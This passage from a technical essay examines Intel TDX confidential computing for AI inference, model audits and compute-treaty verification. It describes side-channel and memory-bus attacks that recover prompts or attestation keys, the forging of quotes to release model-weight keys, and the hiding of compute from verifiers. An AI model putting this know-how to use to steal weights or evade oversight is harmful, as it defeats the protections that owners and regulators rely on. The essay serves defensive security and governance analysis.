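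These attacks threaten keys more than weights. The multiplications that make up most of a model's computation access the same addresses whatever the weights are, so the access pattern reveals almost nothing about them. But an attacker who already has the encrypted weights needs only the decryption key to read them, and that key is typically 32 bytes long. Well-written cryptographic software protects against single-stepping by performing the same operations for every key. The AI company has to make sure its image uses such software throughout.

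Prompts are harder to protect. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recorded which 64-byte lines of memory an unmodified TD was accessing. It combined two sources of information. The TDX module lets the hypervisor block pages of a TD's memory, which is needed for tasks such as migration, and reports when the TD tries to use a blocked page. Within a page, small timing differences show which lines are in the cache. Google's reviewers had warned about the blocking function in 2023 but could not test it.

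The team applied this to the tokeniser, which splits a prompt into the numbered pieces of text that a language model processes. The tokeniser looks up each piece in a table, at a position that depends on the text. An observer who knows where each entry is can therefore reconstruct the prompt from the sequence of lookups, even though every entry is encrypted.

The experiment used llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. The researchers observed the tokeniser once for each of 500 questions, then used another language model to tidy the result. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, measured by the number of characters that would have to change. They recovered 287 questions perfectly with Llama and 316 with Gemma. In a second test, which used prompts containing invented personal profiles, they obtained complete credit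 card details from 79.2% of the prompts with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. Tokenising a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, which a user would hardly notice.

The attacker first has to find the table in memory, which took about six hours and thousands of the attacker's own prompts. The result remains valid until the program restarts. The test machine had one processor core and ran the whole model on the CPU. A busy server that processes many prompts at once would probably produce a noisier record. Adding a GPU in CC mode would not prevent the attack, because the tokeniser normally runs on the CPU.

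Intel replied in its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TD can prevent such leaks if developers follow its guidance on side channels. For a tokeniser, this means making the memory accesses independent of the text. Hornetz's team tried an "oblivious" table, which conceals the entry the program is reading. Looking up each token took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds, and the team considered the slowdown acceptable for short prompts.

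In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic about the standard method. On a TDX machine with an H100, they found that a tuned version made a complete tokeniser about 19 times slower and the wait for the first token 3.1 times longer on average. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU caused a 632-fold slowdown.

Their own design is much faster. It keeps several shuffled copies of the table and reshuffles each after a limited number of lookups. Because the table never changes during use, the other copies can serve lookups while one is being reshuffled. The software also tokenises later parts of a prompt while the GPU processes earlier ones. For long prompts like those that production services handle, the wait for the first token matched that of an unprotected tokeniser with three of the four models tested. The host can still see how long a prompt is.

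Intel's reply is therefore correct, but acting on it takes a lot of work from developers. When Intel replied in April 2026, Lee's team still considered a practical oblivious tokeniser an unsolved problem. Their solution covers the tokeniser and the step that turns the model's output back into text. Any other program in the TD that handles prompts, such as a search index or a content filter, could leak in a similar way and would need its own protection.

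Intel could reduce the leakage itself. Hornetz and colleagues propose letting a TD forbid the hypervisor from blocking its pages, since many TDs never need page blocking. They also propose separating the host's and the TD's cache entries, but that would require new processors.

### Physical attacks

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works because writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext each time. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and a DDR5 memory module and records the traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected.

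Suppose a program writes one of two values to a fixed address, depending on the next bit of a secret. The observer sees only two ciphertexts, in an order such as A, B, B, A. The secret is then either 0110 or 1001, and knowing one bit is enough to tell which. The program may take exactly the same time for both values, so software techniques that prevent timing attacks do not help. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted keys from OpenSSL's signing code, which follows those techniques.

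Signing keys are especially vulnerable. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is the hash of the signed document, n is a public constant and k is a secret number that the signer uses only once. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

A single observed signature can therefore be enough. On TDX, the attack recovers the complete provisioning certification key, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of a software attack on AMD processors.

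This key certifies the key that signs a server's quotes. With it, the researchers could forge quotes for nonexistent TDs, containing any measurements they chose. The key came from a fully updated machine, so the forged quotes passed verification as up to date. The researchers then presented a forged quote with a GPU attestation from another computer, and the verifier accepted the pair. SecurityWeek reported that the team described this as breaking GPU attestation as well.

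An attacker can forge quotes with a key from any genuine TDX machine, including one they bought, without access to the server that hosts the model. Suppose an AI company's key-release service checks a quote's signatures, versions and measurements but not which machine produced it. An attacker who has the encrypted weights can send the service a forged quote with the correct measurements, receive the decryption key in an ordinary program and decrypt the weights. An attacker who can also redirect a hospital's traffic could pose as the model server and read the hospital's prompts. Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft.

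In their December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect TDX's signatures.

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a $159 device could also interfere with it. The device makes the memory module discard a write without the processor noticing, so the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. DDRop is the first attack using a device on the memory bus to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

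The researchers discarded the writes with which the TDX module clears a new page table. Data the attacker had left in that memory then served as the page table, giving a TD the attacker controlled access to other memory. They used this access to put a victim's TD into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original state, which left the victim's attestation unchanged. This attack worked only with logical integrity, TDX's default. They could also give a malicious TD the build-time measurement of a trusted one, even with cryptographic integrity. Installing the device takes minutes, and the attacker can do the rest remotely through software.

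AMD, like Intel, treats TEE.fail as outside its threat model. The TEE.fail researchers believe that microcode cannot fix the problem, because the encryption method is part of the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) agrees and considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic. The consumer version of SGX resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Software can add some randomness to the data it writes, though this is likely to add substantial overhead. In 2025, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

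### Proving where a machine is

Since a patch cannot stop someone from physically probing the hardware, several groups want attestation to establish that a machine is in a data centre where outsiders cannot reach it. An ordinary attestation quote identifies the code and the processor but not the machine's location.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for endorsements of Intel machines, signed by the machine's owner, such as a cloud provider. The verifier checks that the machine's identity in Intel's certificate matches the identity in the endorsement. This defeats a forger who has taken a key from a private server, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server, which no cloud provider has endorsed. Sakurai's system works similarly for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and adds about 5 milliseconds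 to the time needed to verify a TDX quote.

Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds a second root of trust controlled by the data-centre operator. The scheme uses a TPM, a standard security component in many servers. Sakurai objects that TPMs have their own weaknesses and that a hardware TPM takes about half a second to produce its evidence.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies less on any single organisation because its members jointly maintain a public register of processors and their locations. To add a machine, members collect evidence, such as by visiting it in person, and a majority must then approve the entry. This makes it harder for one dishonest company to vouch for a server in its own back room, but the process is slow and costly for a large fleet.

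A machine's location also matters for relay attacks. Many services tie attestation to an encrypted internet connection so that the client knows which TD it has reached. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this and found that none stopped an attacker from relaying the evidence and diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Sakurai argues that diversion is harmless if the client accepts only machines in secure data centres, since an attacker could then divert the connection only to another well-guarded machine running the same code.

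All these schemes narrow the group of people who could attack, but the customer still depends on the data centre's physical security. A cloud administrator working remotely can't install a probe, but a technician with access to the racks can. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and governments that compel access to hardware. An attacker could extract a server's key before the server reaches the data centre, and the provider would endorse a machine whose key was already stolen. Sakurai suggests that operators installing a server reset its attestation identity.

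## What secure hosting and governance proposals ask of TDX

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the attacker. An AI company that hides prompts from a cloud provider's staff faces a much weaker adversary than a government that suspects a rival state of breaking a treaty, yet proposals for both cases rely on the same hardware.

### Protecting weights and prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a service in which the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the company that runs the servers each treat the other two as attackers. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. The paper handles data protection and model protection separately because a service may offer only one of them. For example, if the hosting company decrypts prompts before passing them to the TEE, it can read the prompts but not the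 weights.

The program inside the TEE is a generic model loader with no secrets of its own, so all three parties can inspect it.

The design has three options for where to run the key-release service. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's cloud account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who runs the service on its own machine avoids that risk but has to write the attestation checks correctly. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. Wherever the service runs, its policy must stop accepting old images once someone finds a flaw in them. Otherwise an attacker can start one of those images and use the flaw to steal the weights.

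The most demanding requirements come from RAND, a US research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, aim to stop attackers that range from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels and asks for three assurances:

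- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- The code in the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed.

TDX does not protect against physical attacks on the memory bus, which Intel excludes from its threat model. A TD can generate a key in its private memory, but the key is lost when the TD stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping one enclave running permanently to hold the key, which complicates the engineering. TDX can also prove which code is running, but people have to audit that code.

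An operator aiming for SL4 or SL5 could therefore use TDX against remote intruders, but would need guards, locked cages and inspections to provide the physical protection that TDX lacks. In RAND's online security guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists TDX among its off-the-shelf options and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. This could mislead such an operator, because TEE.fail and DDRop disproved the claim for TDX.

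The weights also need equal protection everywhere else they are held. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon and Google chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, might help an owner apply one policy everywhere. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

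### What companies have deployed

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated model server. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the server runs in a confidential virtual machine, on TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in CC mode. The machine starts from a read-only file system, and a policy restricts which programs can run, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The customer's software checks the attestation result, then encrypts each request with a key generated inside the TEE.

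The adversary here is an insider at Cohere or the cloud provider, or an intruder with the same access. TDX suits this case well as long as the insider works remotely, though a hostile host could still attempt an attack like TDXRay, even on a dedicated server. Cohere acknowledges that side channels and "deep physical access" remain risks. Its examples of the latter, such as invasive chip probing, make physical attacks sound harder than they proved to be in 2025.

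Apple has also adopted TDX. Its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that Apple devices send to a server, has expanded from Apple's own data centres to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip as the hardware. NVIDIA says the models are Apple's, built with Google on the technology behind Gemini. Apple's requirements include "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker must not be able to steer a chosen user's requests to a compromised machine.

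Some of Google's confidential AI machines use AMD processors rather than Intel processors with TDX. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announces one such series, which has NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. It also says that customers of Confidential Space, Google's service for sharing sensitive data, can have Intel's attestation service check the evidence instead of Google's service. This removes Google from the check but increases the customer's reliance on Intel, which then both certifies the processor and checks its evidence.

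In May 2026, none of the main frontier APIs offered customers attested inference, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, but not Microsoft's Azure. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, because Google and Amazon already sold confidential machines. This may be changing, since OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

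Google and Meta also run private AI services, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. But a company's statement that it uses a TEE has little value if outsiders cannot check it, and *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify.

### Attested code can still be unsafe

Two providers that sell TEE-based inference reported breaches in November 2026, and neither attacker had to break the TEE. Miller writes that the breached server at Phala was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attack also went through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. He thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

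The other breach, at NEAR AI, is more worrying because the flaw was in the attested code. NEAR AI served models with SGLang, an open-source program whose administrative function for updating weights can turn incoming data into running code. NEAR AI had not set a password for this function, and a separate bug in its own proxy let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker combined the two flaws to run malicious code. A customer who checked the attestation beforehand would presumably have found the expected image.

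The usual reply is to let outsiders read the source code and confirm that the running image was built from it. They can confirm this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that without a reproducible build, whoever controls the build could add a function that leaks weights or prompts, even if everyone has approved the source.

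*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that fully reproducible builds are still uncommon. Developers often rely on a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, which adds another party to trust. The measurement also has to cover every setting that affects the program's behaviour. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it stressed that an operator could change a program's behaviour without changing its hash by using settings that the measurement left out, such as environment variables.

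Public code also needs competent reviewers. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it noticed that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, but it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Miller describes another weakness in the encryption of a service called Venice, which four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed. Trusting attested code requires inspectable, reproducible builds, but these cases suggest that occasional volunteer review is not enough.

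### Private audits of a model

An auditor may need to test a model whose developer will not hand over the weights. The auditor, for its part, wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
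2. A TEE starts from a public image and generates a key pair. Its attestation covers the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The TEE hashes what it has received and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the process. Only one overall result comes out.
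5. The TEE signs an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes it in a public log.
6. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE loads it and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The last step addresses a gap in ordinary audits, where a developer could submit a safe model for testing and then deploy a different one.

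The team's prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with the model compressed to four bits per weight to fit in memory. The team tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The same compressed model scored 52.6% on a CPU outside the enclave, so the enclave probably had little effect on accuracy.

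The prototype was slow, mainly because it ran on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, compared with 2.04 on the same number of CPU cores outside it and 202 on the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running on CPUs because it needed a larger machine. According to the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave.

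Schnabl and colleagues say the protocol is compatible with TDX but leave a TDX version to future work. It should carry over without much change. A TD can put a hash of the model, test and result into the 64 bytes it supplies for its quote. A GPU in CC mode would remove most of the slowdown. Schnabl's team guessed that a GPU version might cost five times as much as ordinary inference, which now looks pessimistic because Wang's team measured throughput losses of around 20% on an H100 with TDX. Schnabl's team also expected to be limited to one GPU, but Blackwell supports eight.

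Physical security is a bigger obstacle. The protocol's threat model includes attackers with physical access, and the team relies on memory encryption to stop them. On TDX, a developer who extracted a key from any genuine machine could forge the attestation in step 5 and publish a passing result for a test that never ran. Running the audit on several brands of TEE would make forgery harder, because the attacker would have to break all of them, but it would also make leaks more likely, because breaking any one would expose the weights and questions. An auditor that hosts the test in its own secure building can prevent forgery by the developer, but the developer then has to trust the auditor not to probe the machine.

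Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software. They nevertheless expect current confidential-computing hardware to be hackable. That may be tolerable when a developer cooperates voluntarily and has little reason to cheat.

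### Compute rules and treaties

A treaty might limit the size of training runs, or require safety tests before a model's release. Its verifier would have to confirm that a state's declarations about its computing are true and complete. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, propose six largely independent layers of evidence. The first is security features in the chips, including confidential computing. The others are taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

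In the first layer, chips would sign certificates describing their work. A certificate could show that a model came from particular code and data, or that a text came from a particular model and prompt. This evidence would be more direct than power meter readings because the chip processes the code and data itself.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes similar uses. A developer might prove that it ran a safety test, that it did not train on a prohibited dataset, or that its training stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the model. Ansari considers TDX more relevant than SGX because it could isolate a whole virtual machine used for training, but classifies attestation of AI workloads as requiring research and development. One reason given, the lack of support for multiple GPUs, is out of date, although eight GPUs in a server are still far fewer than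 the hundreds or thousands in a frontier training run.

For inference, Ansari's later taxonomy, *Beyond Training*, rates attestation as "near-term", or about two to three years away. The difference is partly due to method, since this rating reflects whether the commercial technology exists, not how well it resists attack. A separate analysis of resistance to attack found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement, as a second rater checked only seven of the 20 and gave exactly the same rating to five.

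Gloria Z, who wrote her post as a governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best case for using TEEs anyway. Companies are already building attested inference because customers want privacy. An auditor could request the same evidence as a customer and use it to check that every prompt passes through the required safety filters, without reading any prompts. This seems realistic for a domestic regulator dealing with companies that mostly want to comply. Ansari expects firms that evade rules to use mainly software attacks, which TDX was built to resist.

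### When the suspect owns the building

Under a treaty, the suspected party controls the data centre and can attach any hardware to the memory bus. Gloria Z considers key extraction a relatively easy attack in this situation.

Ansari answers that treaty hardware only has to be tamper-evident, like the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections. Ansari argues that a state might defeat a few chips in a laboratory but could not defeat thousands without leaving traces. TEE.fail weakens this argument, because a single stolen key can sign quotes for any number of machines that do not exist. A verifier could require every quote to come from a registered server, so that the state would need a key from each server it wanted to misrepresent. But the TEE.fail device is cheap and reusable, so a state could afford to extract those keys too. Baker and colleagues suggest countering physical attacks with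 tamper-evident cameras. TDX evidence would then be useful again, but only while the cameras and inspectors can be relied on.

A rival state also has to trust the manufacturers. Anyone who controls Intel's certification keys could produce valid quotes for any measurement without owning a TDX processor, and anyone who controls NVIDIA's keys could similarly forge GPU reports. China would have reason to fear that the US government could obtain such keys, and the United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips. Baker's team notes that Huawei has developed or announced a form of confidential computing.

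Gloria Z points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which both sides could inspect, and to schemes that spread trust over several parties' keys. Baker's team adds that inspectors would need a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design, which is still an unsolved research problem. New designs would not help with chips already in use, and replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

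Cryptographic proofs could avoid reliance on a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on proofs that a particular model produced a response, and suggests these proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. In June, Gloria Z estimated the slowdown from such proofs at several orders of magnitude.

### Machines left unreported

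Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that take part. The host of an attested TD can start a second virtual machine on the same server, without any monitoring, and the first has no way of detecting it. Gloria Z estimates how much a small omission could matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and hides 1% of its capacity. To reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, it would need

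10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days.

A verifier could require every chip in the building to attest, and could compare the declared work with power use and network traffic. It could send surprise challenges that a GPU can answer in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. It could also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs, possibly inside confidential virtual machines to keep the model and data private. Gloria Z is unsure how precise power and network measurements can be, and they would have to be very precise to detect a 1% discrepancy.

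None of these checks applies to a data centre that the verifier does not know about. To find one, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the tracking of chips from the factory. They also discuss chips that would stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden data centre useless. TDX has no such function, and a state could reasonably object to hardware that a foreign power can switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Making the chips tamper-proof remains a major technical challenge.
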